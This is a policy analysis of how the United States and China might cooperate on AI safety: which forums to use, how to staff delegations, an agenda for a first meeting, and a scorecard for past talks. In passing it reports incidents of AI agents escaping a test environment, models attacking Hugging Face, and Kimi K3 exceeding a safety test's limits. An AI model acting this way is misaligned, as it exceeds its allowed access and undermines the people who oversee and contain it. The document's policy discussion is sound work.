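The series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host decides whom to invite, and the declarations are voluntary. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration. The United States refused to sign in Paris, but in New Delhi in February 2026 both countries joined more than 80 others in endorsing a general declaration.

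Government AI safety and security institutes have a network, which started in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network has no authority over companies, but its members test models together. In July 2025 they published the results of an exercise that tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or posed cybersecurity risks.

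The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, while APEC has 21 member economies, including Taiwan. The United States and China belong to both, and neither forum can enforce what its leaders agree. G20 leaders endorsed broad principles for AI in 2019, but the United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg and, as this year's host, wants the group to stay out of AI governance. APEC's latest texts, both from 19 November, are a general outlook and the *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (Xinhua, 2026).

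China's answer to these forums is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. The United States is not a member. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Beijing has announced no inspection or enforcement powers for WAICO.

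Experts at a Brookings meeting a week later called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with Stan's count of ten, since that would be about a third of the membership. Their point about commitments is stronger, because the organisation has not yet produced anything since it was founded.

### How the forums compare

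The judgements below describe what each forum can do now, and the entry for the US–China channel assumes that both governments staff it.

| | US–China channel | UN panel and Dialogue | AI summits | Institutes' network | G20 and APEC | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, if someone answers | Months | About a year | Weeks or months | About a year | Unknown |
| Coverage of frontier developers | Nearly all | Nearly all, indirectly | Nearly all, if they volunteer | American and British; Chinese only through released models | Nearly all, indirectly | Chinese only |
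| Confidentiality | High | Low | Low | Fairly high | Low, except in side meetings | Unknown |
| Technical depth | Low so far | High in the panel, low in the Dialogue | Mixed | High | Low | Unknown |
| Means of checking | No shared means | None | None | Joint tests | None | None announced |
| Acceptance by others | Low | High | Moderate | High among members | Moderate | High among members, low in the West |
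| Survival when relations sour | Low | High | Moderate | High, without China | High | High, without the United States |

Two governments can move quickly because each has only one other to persuade. Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September, and the presidents agreed on a channel within five days. The UN launched its Dialogue in September 2025, held the first session more than nine months later, and will hold the second ten months after that. The panel can work faster than the Dialogue. By September it had published an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July.

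Consensus becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If every government had a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, and each decided independently, two governments would both accept about 90% of the time, while all 21 members of APEC would accept only 34% of the time. The real difference is probably smaller, since governments influence one another and the United States and China are more likely to object than most. Large groups can also agree quickly after a shared scare, as governments did when they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

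The US–China channel covers frontier developers well because the two governments have legal authority over nearly all of them. The UN's members do too, but getting the companies to attend its meetings is harder. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that both firms would probably brief the September session, but the company heads named in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) all run American firms. The AI summits have sometimes done better. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments.

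Only a small group can keep secrets. US and Chinese climate negotiators kept their talks private for nine months, which nobody could expect of 193 delegations. The institutes can also share work before it is public, as British and American testers did with Kimi K3. At the G20 and APEC, confidential conversations happen in separate meetings between leaders, so the forum itself adds little.

The institutes' network has the most technical depth, since its members employ people who test models. The UN panel has expertise but no models to test, and some experts at the Brookings meeting found the Geneva discussion abstract. Governments consulted for the UN Dialogue ranked building poorer countries' AI capacity first, whereas nearly every other group ranked safety first. Delegates at a UN session are therefore likely to spend much of their time on access to AI, which matters greatly to most members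 but does little to contain a runaway agent. The US–China channel scores low on technical depth for now because economic officials run it and no technical working group is publicly known.

None of the forums has inspectors. The institutes come closest to checking, because several of them can run the same test on the same model and compare results, but they can only test models they have access to. Washington and Beijing would have to rely on their own intelligence, company reports and tests of published models. The UN could one day set up an inspectorate like the one that monitors civilian nuclear material, but both governments would have to consent.

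The UN is the easiest forum for other countries to accept. In this autumn's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Bilateral talks would be even more exclusive, with only two countries taking part.

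Multilateral meetings are also more likely than bilateral talks to continue when the two countries quarrel. China suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022, but both countries attended the UN climate conference in Egypt that November. The same month, Biden and Xi agreed at the G20 summit in Bali to resume their dialogues. Their meetings at Woodside and in Lima took place around APEC summits, as did Trump's with Xi in Busan and Shenzhen. On AI, these summits have probably done more good by bringing the two presidents to the same city than through their joint declarations.

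A forum can survive even if its delegates agree on nothing, and the United States has avoided several meetings for reasons unrelated to China. The UN Dialogue might not last, because its current mandate covers only one more session.

### What the split at Shenzhen means for the choice of forum

At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. But Trump also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes. According to China's account of their meeting, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though the account describes no safety mechanism.

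Xi wants both global AI rules and coordination with Washington, while Trump rejects global rules but accepts coordination. Their preferences therefore overlap on bilateral talks, at least while Trump is president. Insisting on a global forum first would probably mean waiting until his term ends in January 2029.

In September 2025, before the summit, Kratsios said the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. The article adds that Washington preferred to work with like-minded countries. But Kratsios was objecting to control by an international body, and the United States still belongs to the institutes' network and signed the New Delhi declaration. It is more likely to join a forum that measures risks or compares tests than one that writes rules.

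Beijing's preference for wide forums also deserves some scrutiny, because in WAICO it can set the agenda without American opposition, and its support for global rules at the UN remains untested. If China offered to submit its models to tests designed by a UN panel, that would be better evidence of its commitment to such rules than speeches in favour of cooperation.

### Ways to combine them

The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy as taking place at three levels at once: groups of like-minded states, the narrow US–China deal on incidents, and UN bodies open to all states, where the other efforts might eventually come together.

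The United States and China could agree on something first and open it to others later, as they did with their climate targets. Washington and Moscow set another precedent with chemical weapons, agreeing in 1989 to exchange data on their stockpiles and try out inspections, and in 1990 to destroy most of their weapons. The 1990 agreement never entered into force, but the bilateral work helped a wider negotiation in Geneva, which produced a global ban in 1993. Starting with two countries is quick and keeps early mistakes private, but there is still no wider negotiation on AI that could build on the result.

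A small group that included American allies would bring in skills and hardware that the United States and China lack. Britain has an experienced testing institute, South Korea makes memory chips, and Singapore has working relations with both powers. But Beijing would see these countries as American allies and ask for partners of its own, perhaps Brazil or Indonesia, both founders of WAICO. A group of eight could still do technical work, though it would be slower than bilateral talks and more likely to leak. It would also give other countries some assurance that Washington and Beijing were not settling everything between themselves.

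The United States and China could also lead talks within a larger body. The Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which began meeting in Geneva in 1962, had the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairs. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The other members then won real concessions, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, although India rejected it and has never signed.

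An equivalent for AI would have Washington and Beijing co-chair a working group under the UN Dialogue, but Trump's views make that unlikely soon. As a more modest start, members of the institutes' network could invite their Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, to one joint test of a published model. That would require no treaty and no Chinese membership in the network, and either side could stop after the first test.

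The experts at the Brookings meeting doubted that the UN would achieve much on AI without US–China cooperation on specific issues. One suggested that the UN should coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. This suits an approach that combines bilateral talks with multilateral forums, but coordination depends on participation, and the experts agreed that American participation would improve any forum's chances of success.

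### Which tasks suit which forum

Washington and Beijing should send urgent warnings directly to each other and to any other country whose systems are in danger, because a message that has to pass through an international meeting would arrive too late. The 1986 nuclear accident convention combines direct and multilateral reporting. It lets a country notify affected states itself or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which also receives the facts.

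Wider forums can settle what counts as an incident. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman wanted secure channels that would also reach technical experts and the operators of essential services, according to Xinhua. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, already has a way of classifying incidents, and California and New York have coordinated their definitions. If Washington and Beijing created a separate reporting form, a company might have to describe the same escaped AI agent in three different ways while the agent was still running.

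**Shared testing standards** depend more on engineers than on ministers, so the institutes' network is the natural place to start, with Chinese testers as guests. If American and Chinese teams tested the same open-weight model for hacking ability and got scores of 40% and 65%, they could compare their prompts, tools and time limits to find out why. Once several countries get similar results, the International Organization for Standardization, in which both the United States and China take part, could turn the method into a formal standard. Sensitive biological tests should stay in a much smaller group. The work could still split, as some Brookings experts expect will happen with standards on AI agents.

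Limits on training would have to begin with the United States and China, because no one else can make them effective. The countries that supply the hardware would come next. APEC includes three of them, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but not the Netherlands, and all 21 members would have to agree. Beijing would also oppose any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Matching national rules on chip sales and data centres would avoid that problem, though they would be easier to abandon than a treaty. A UN agreement could follow if other countries became able to train frontier models. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed a narrower measure, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. It could start at the UN now, and every country might support it. The ban would regulate how people use models but would not limit the training of stronger ones.

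Rules for open-weight models need both bilateral talks and the UN Dialogue. Washington and Beijing could agree on which dangerous abilities a developer must test for before publishing a model, since their companies release most of the strongest open-weight models. But France and other countries also have developers, and businesses across Africa and Asia rely on free models, so the two governments should take a draft to the Dialogue before it takes effect. Many governments there would share Delangue's view that open tools help spread capabilities. They could first respond to a draft at the May 2027 session in New York, if Washington and Beijing had one ready by then.

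## Choosing the mandate, delegations and agenda

Washington and Beijing would have to agree on any draft in their own talks before taking it to New York in May 2027. Each government must therefore decide how much its delegates may agree to, who they should be and what they should discuss. Neither has published its instructions, and most of the detailed advice so far comes from American think tanks and former officials.

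### How much to seek

The R Street Institute tells Washington to talk but sign nothing. Delegates could set up crisis channels and look for common views on military AI, but not accept limits that a dishonest country would evade. This is good advice if the most likely mistake is a promise that binds American companies but not Chinese ones. But it also rules out agreements that don't restrict any company, such as a page that names an incident channel's duty officers and sets a deadline for replies. The channel needs written procedures like these, and without them it would stay as vague as it is now.

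MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, would follow Sheehan's "safety in parallel", in which specialists from government agencies regularly exchange technical practices. They cite the Lima statement as a case in which both presidents already thought that humans should control nuclear weapons and had only to negotiate when and how to say so. Agreed red lines could come later, once the two sides trust each other a little more. This approach is right if both countries want safer models for their own reasons and mainly lack know-how. It has little to offer when safety means holding back a profitable model. The exchanges could also continue for years without anyone learning much, because neither government would have promised anything specific.

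McGuire would keep the talks just as narrow while tightening export controls to widen the American lead. He sees only two other ways to change Beijing's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls and hope for good faith, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. By his account, American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before that crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months of it. Chinese leaders have no memory of a comparable crisis to make them cautious.

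McGuire's plan is right if China's progress depends heavily on American technology and Beijing makes concessions when it is behind. Its main weakness is that the pressure could end the talks before producing any leverage. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre in Beijing, describes how a cycle of pressure and retaliation might start. Washington has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model's use internally. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington moved to tighten the chip controls, but nobody yet knows whether the two countries' technical staff can work together under such pressure.

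The most ambitious proposal is the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). "Pacing" here means moderating the speed of AI development so that methods of control can keep up, an idea that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies endorsed in an open letter. The think tank argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to listen, because a runaway AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Chinese leaders probably expect such a system to come from an American laboratory in a hurry, not from a Chinese one. It wanted the September talks to work toward five results:

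- an urgent line for safety warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
- a declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents on loss of control.

By the end of September, the governments had agreed on the line in broad terms and on a further exchange in November that would not be about pacing. They had announced none of the rest. Pacing is the right aim if developers are close to losing control of their models, because exchanging test methods would then be too slow. But neither government has shown any interest in it. On 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later, China's Foreign Ministry pushed back against American companies' calls to slow down and warned of "fear-mongering"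 (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*).

All four proposals are advice to Washington. Beijing's wishes are harder to find in detail, but before the September talks, a post by the state broadcaster, China Central Television, said that Washington should separate genuine security threats from technological competition and prove that any rules also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met the second condition, because this year it restricted the release of models from Anthropic and OpenAI but left Chinese open-weight models alone. That seems too generous, because the administration keeps its framework for reviewing models secret, so Chinese officials can't see what it requires.

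The proposals differ more about what to do outside the meetings than about what delegates should do in them. A workable mandate for now would let delegates exchange technical practices, sign procedures for the incident channel, and ask about pacing without promising anything. The R Street Institute would object only to signing the procedures. McGuire's pressure campaign could continue alongside the talks.

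### What went wrong in Geneva

Two officials who worked on technology policy, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, co-led the American delegation to the May 2024 meeting. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. McGuire and Singer both say that American technical experts faced Chinese diplomats who complained about chip controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch.

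Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June 2026 briefing, gives a different account of the Americans. It says that both governments relied on generalists and that technical expertise was "sorely lacking". The two accounts may differ because "expert" can mean someone who understands AI well or someone whose agency tests models or has power over their release. China's announcement of the meeting also listed officials from its science, industry and internet agencies, so describing the whole Chinese delegation as diplomats is probably too simple.

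Beijing had a reason to raise chips, since Chinese companies and officials regard US export controls on chips as the biggest obstacle to their AI development. A Chinese official who spent a day discussing AI safety without mentioning the controls would have had to justify that at home. Better-matched delegations would not remove that motive, but they would give the technical experts counterparts to talk to while senior officials argued about chips.

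### The dispute over Treasury's lead

The R Street Institute argues that the Trump administration risks repeating Beijing's 2024 mistake of sending the wrong kind of official. It accepts that the Treasury is suited to talks about tariffs and currencies, but says the department has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". A senior administration official defended the choice by telling Curi and Caputo that Bessent and Greer are "the point guys on China". Their September agenda in New York also covered trade and rare earths.

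Administration officials have also argued about the Treasury's role. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that in June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Their dispute was about the response to Anthropic's models rather than the China talks, but the same agencies would have to supply the experts for both.

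Bessent's critics are right that his department lacks expertise, since the Treasury doesn't test AI models. The Asia Society also expects his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. But Trump trusts him, and he has a regular counterpart in He Lifeng. If Washington put Cairncross in charge, it would have to find out whom Beijing considered his equal, and the two would have to build a working relationship. It makes more sense to keep Bessent as chairman and send him with people who know how to test AI models.

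### Why neither government can send one agency

The Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people in power know little about testing frontier models, and the experts have little authority. An effective delegation must cover five jobs, which both governments have spread across many bodies.

| Job | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | CAISI; the Energy Department for nuclear dangers | Several institutes, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
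| Judge threats to national security | The National Security Agency and other security agencies | The ministries of state security and public security |
| Regulate or promote the industry | The Commerce Department | The Cyberspace Administration and the industry and planning ministries |
| Conduct diplomacy | The State Department, with the Treasury leading at present | The Foreign Ministry, with He Lifeng leading at present |
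| Reach the president directly | Bessent | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff |

CAISI is the clearest American example of the gap. The main AI companies let it test their models, but only voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations, though its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out the next month. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would be able to keep a promise.

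China's nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutes rather than an agency. The association doesn't test models, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, which would make it awkward to invite. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the agencies that regulate AI at home. He Lifeng outranks them, but his main responsibilities are finance and trade.

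In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, and worried that he would make the meeting too political. Cai would also have brought a link to the Cyberspace Administration, which he helps to oversee and He Lifeng does not. Sending a senior politician is a problem only if no technical experts come with him.

The two governments could divide the work between two levels. Bessent and He would open each session, settle disputes and report to their presidents. A permanent working group of testers and regulators would meet more often, with written authority to decide small matters such as the wording of a form or the date of a test message. Career officials should run the group's office on the American side, so that it can continue after a change of president. The Asia Society says the Geneva channel was lost partly because it was not based in any agency with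 technical staff.

### What former officials think could work

Before the September summit, Kimmel surveyed seven former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people who worked on AI safety or took part in Track II talks. Each person gave twelve possible topics two ratings from 1 to 5, one for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress, and one for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

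Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they disagreed about what was possible. The former officials gave better than even odds only to nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software, while the Track II and safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led the list:

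- misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks
- biosecurity controls on models
- dangers from terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors
- nuclear risk.

The former officials therefore did not expect three of the four leading topics to succeed. Such topics can still rank highly because a high score for value makes up for a low one for feasibility. For example, if the two scores are added, a topic with 2.8 for feasibility and 4.8 for value would rank above one with 3.2 and 4.0, by 7.6 to 7.2. A government that needs an early success should look at feasibility alone, while one that can accept some failures should use the combined list.

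The survey is too small to settle close comparisons. If one of the seven officials changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would rise by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals, so they may share an outlook. Kimmel also identifies no Chinese officials among them, even though Beijing's willingness is half of what "feasibility" measures. The former officials' pessimism still deserves weight because they have watched negotiations with China fail, though most of that experience came before AI agents started breaking into companies' computer systems.

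### What the two countries' documents have in common

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. They collected the documents in April 2024, and researchers who read both languages picked out 430 passages about AI risks or governance. Two of them then separately judged whether the countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and discussed any disagreements.

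Researchers found strong overlap between the US and China on four subjects: unreliable systems, telling users how a system works, consulting outside experts, and using AI itself to improve safety. Overlap on dangerous capabilities was moderate overall but varied widely within that category. Both countries worried about chemical and biological weapons, although a Chinese standard that mentioned them in early 2024 omitted them in a later draft. Chinese documents gave much less coverage to AI that manipulates people or copies itself. Overlap was weak on privacy, legal liability and controls on computing power.

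The study is already dated. About 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order on AI that Trump has since cancelled. China's cybersecurity standards committee also published a new framework in September 2025 that covers weapons misuse and loss of control, according to the Asia Society. Siddiqui and his co-authors also warn that common ground doesn't show where talks would do the most good. For example, two governments can agree that AI should be reliable without having anything urgent to discuss about it.

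The studies by Siddiqui and colleagues and by Kimmel are not fully independent, because Kimmel took some of the twelve topics from the earlier study. Comparing them is still useful, since a topic that looks promising in both documents and practice is a safer choice than one that looks promising in only one of them.

| Topic | Kimmel's survey | Siddiqui and colleagues | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
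| Weapons misuse by non-state actors | Near the top when value counts | Fairly strong overlap; suited to government talks | First meeting |
| Nuclear risk | Better than even odds | Nuclear command not covered | First meeting, with defence officials |
| Repairing open-source software | Better than even odds | Both countries favour using AI for defence | Second meeting |
| Loss of control | Not among the leaders | Mainly an American concern in 2024 | First meeting, through real incidents |
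| Reliability of ordinary products | Not among the leaders | Strong overlap | Standards bodies |

Software repair does well in both but should probably wait. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report new flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials would fear that Chinese hackers might use a flaw before anyone repaired it. Chinese officials know that American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. Before anyone shared a flaw, the working group would need rules on who may see it and for how long.

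### An agenda for a first meeting

The first meeting with proper technical delegations could fit into six hours. Most of that time should go to work that produces something both sides can use the next day.

| Minutes | Subject | What the delegates should take home |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Who tests models in each country, and who can act on the results | A list of names and telephone numbers |
| 90 | The incident channel: both sides fill in a draft form for the same invented cases | A form, and a list of the cases they judged differently |
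| 90 | One real incident from each country | What caused it, and what the developer changed |
| 60 | How each country organises tests for weapons misuse | When testing happens, and who can delay a release |
| 45 | Human control of weapons | One wording of the Shenzhen understanding, or a list of differences |
| 30 | Pacing: which test results would lead each government to hold back a model | An answer, even if it is "none" |
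| 15 | The next meeting | A date, and one task for each side |

To discuss real incidents, the Center for American Progress suggests that the Americans begin by giving a technical briefing on how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and taking questions. The Chinese could then explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 went outside the limits of a safety test. Each government would have to admit a failure, but both failures are already public. Engineers from the companies should do most of the talking, using an account their governments have cleared.

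The delegates would not discuss chip controls or accusations of distillation. Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels, which already deal with them. Open-weight models could come up, since Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected to discuss both open and closed models. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit that conversation to making open models safer, because China would see any pressure to stop publishing them as an attempt to hold back its companies.

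Two weeks before the meeting, the governments should exchange lists of delegates and agree on the agenda in both languages. Kimmel also suggests asking companies and researchers for written advice, as Washington did before it set up the Board of Trade. They could say which safety problems they can't solve without the other country's help.

### Signs of trouble

A mismatch between the two sides will appear first in their lists of delegates. If one side names AI testers and the other names only diplomats or trade officials, the governments should postpone the technical items and go ahead with the rest of the meeting. The Asia Society will be watching for Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and has advised the United Nations. His presence would suggest that the Chinese side had come to discuss safety in some depth.

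Delegates will almost certainly complain about chips and distillation on the first morning. This is harmless if it takes ten minutes, but a bad sign if it uses up the time for the incident form. It is normal for a delegate to answer every question at a first meeting by promising to consult superiors. If the same question gets the same answer at the second meeting, the delegation probably lacks the authority to do its job.

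A polished joint statement that circulates before the specialists have met is another reason to worry. Kimmel warns that both governments may want to talk but do nothing, perhaps to look responsible or to delay stronger measures. The R Street Institute instead fears that economic officials will offer numerical limits on AI so that a summit produces a result. The working group can guard against both by reading any draft first and saying whether it describes real work and whether its promises could be checked.

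Each country will keep finding faults in the other's AI products, and some will be real. When China's vulnerability database reported the alleged backdoor in Claude, there was no known working group where Chinese specialists could show their evidence to American ones. Once such a group exists, its members should tell each other about such allegations before they reach the news, even between meetings.

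## How to tell whether the talks have succeeded

A fair judgment of the talks depends on the goals officials wrote down beforehand, because officials who decide afterwards what a meeting was for can nearly always find something it achieved. Two delegations could follow that agenda exactly and change nothing. A dull meeting could also produce the phone number that officials use to stop an accident two years later.

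### Fix the goal and the alternative first

Before each session, a government should write one sentence on what it wants from the talks and one on what it expects to happen without them. The two governments' goals differ. Bessent wants to compare testing methods, keep humans in command and open an alert channel, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. When a reporter asked in September whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the United Nations should be the main channel and called exchanges with Washington "integral" to a stable relationship, Xinhua reported. A friendly session with no technical content might therefore satisfy Beijing without giving Bessent anything he wants.

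A written prediction of what would happen without the talks stops officials from claiming credit for changes that would have happened anyway. Thorbecke cites research by Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. Suppose American officials predict before the first session that the number will rise to six without talks. If seven developers publish results a year later, the officials can credit the talks with about one of them, not two.

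Without official talks, CAISI would still test published Chinese models, and experts would still meet. Thorbecke counts a dozen unofficial or semi-official discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023.

Each expected result needs a deadline, and someone other than the negotiators should decide whether it was met. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could do this, since it has already audited older dialogues with China. Its auditors would need clearance to see the unpublished parts of the talks, but they could report which results were achieved without disclosing the details. China would need its own reviewers, because its negotiators have the same reason as American ones to say the talks were worthwhile.

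### Why a quiet year proves little

The results of talks fall into three groups. Outputs are the deliverables that governments announce, and they are visible immediately. Changes in conduct are things that officials and companies then do, such as running a test, naming staff or sending a warning, and they usually become visible within months. Effects on risk are changes in the likelihood or severity of a disaster, and they may never become visible.

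Suppose that without talks a serious AI incident between the two countries would happen once every two years on average, and that good talks would halve the rate. If incidents come at random, the chance of a quiet year, meaning one with no incidents, is e^(−0.5), or 61%, without talks and e^(−0.25), or 78%, with good talks. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the talks worked or did nothing should be only 56% confident that they worked after one quiet year. Reaching 90% would take almost nine quiet years in a row. One bad year wouldn't prove that the talks had failed either, because even good talks would leave a 22% chance of at least one incident in any given year.

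These rates are invented, and the real ones will change as models become more capable. The talks could do some good even if incidents doubled in a year, if incidents would have tripled without them.

Minor incidents are common enough to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. Prescott cites an Axios report that AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models behaved unexpectedly. If the two governments exchange two warnings one year and nine the next, models may have become more dangerous, or officials may have started to report properly. A better measure is the share of known incidents that led to a warning, which doesn't rise just because models misbehave more often. If victims, researchers and journalists uncover ten serious incidents, and the government responsible had warned the other side about six of them, the rate is 60%.

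Reviewers therefore have to judge the talks mainly by what the two governments do. They have to look for actions that could plausibly reduce harm, such as a quick warning that gives engineers time to disconnect a system, rather than ceremonial gestures between the presidents.

### A scorecard with eight indicators

| Indicator | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Next session | Officials hold it within 30 days of the agreed date, or within six months if they set no date |
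| Technical staff | Each delegation includes at least two people who test models or investigate AI incidents |
| Named contacts | Within 60 days, each side gives the other the names and numbers of duty officers for all hours |
| Agreed triggers | Within 60 days, both sides hold the same written list of events that require a warning |
| Channel test | Within 90 days, an unannounced test message gets a technical reply in two hours |
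| Real notification | A government warns the other within 24 hours of learning of an event on the list |
| Domestic practice | Within a year, either government changes a rule on testing, release or reporting, and documents trace the change to the talks |
| Political crisis | After an event such as a Taiwan arms sale, a military collision or a change of president, the channel still works and sessions resume within six months |

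The deadlines are matters of judgement, and a government can choose others if it does so before the meeting. The test message should come without notice and include a question, because Chinese staff on the Defense Telephone Link answered routine test calls but could not discuss anything sensitive. The domestic change needs written records linking it to the talks, because both countries are changing their AI rules for other reasons.

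Reviewers should also keep a record of four costs:

- a delegate reveals something sensitive that the agencies had not cleared
- a government gives way on an unrelated matter, such as chips or Taiwan, to keep the talks going
- an agency or company postpones a defence and cites the talks as a reason
- an ally learns from the press about wording that affects its own security.

These harms vary too much in severity to be subtracted from the number of passes. A leak that helps a rival build a stronger model could outweigh eight passes, whereas a late briefing might need only an apology. Any serious harm should lead to its own review, whatever the score.

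### Scores for the four meetings so far

In the table below, "unknown" means the public evidence doesn't settle the question, and "not due" means the deadline hasn't passed or the event hasn't happened. Each meeting gets credit for anything that followed from it by 6 December 2026.

| Indicator | Geneva, May 2024 | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
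| Next session | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Not due |
| Technical staff | Fail | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Named contacts | Fail | Fail | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agreed triggers | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Channel test | Fail | Fail | Not due | Not due |
| Real notification | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Domestic practice | Unknown | Unknown | Not due | Not due |
| Political crisis | Fail | Unknown | Not due | Not due |
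| Possible passes | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–7 | 0–7 |

None of the four meetings is confirmed to have met any of the indicators. The two in 2024 failed most of them, and it is too early or too hard to judge the two in 2026.

Officials held no second session of the Geneva talks, and Thorbecke describes a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety. Accounts of the American delegation's expertise differ, but in all of them at least one side had too few technical people. The meeting set up no incident channel, so it fails the criteria for contacts, triggers and the channel test. The dialogue did not continue after the change of president in January 2025. Ordinary diplomats could have passed on a warning without it becoming public. China has since written loss of control into its safety standards, but nobody has shown that the Geneva talks were the reason.

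At Lima, the presidents made a promise about nuclear weapons but arranged no further talks or channel for communication. Nobody outside the two governments knows which experts helped prepare the promise, whether any warning followed, or whether either side changed its nuclear command arrangements, which both keep secret. Neither government is known to have renounced the promise, but no crisis has shown whether they would keep it. The scorecard suits a working dialogue better than a single pledge, so Lima's low marks are weak evidence about whether the pledge was worth making.

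The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government has since said that the session took place.

The governments might argue that the Shenzhen summit was the promised session. Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 21 September that senior officials would meet there in about two months to discuss AI risks. The pass condition requires a session of officials. If a conversation between presidents counted, the Geneva talks would also pass, because Biden and Xi discussed AI in Lima six months later.

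Nobody has published a list of the people who took part in the September talks. The state news agency's account, carried by China Daily, names only He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer. It is also unknown whether the two sides have exchanged the names of duty officers or whether either has sent the other a real notification, because both could have happened in private.

The evidence on triggers is stronger. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in mid-November that the two countries still lacked shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning. The governments could have agreed on a secret list of triggers since then, so the mark would change if either showed one to its reviewers.

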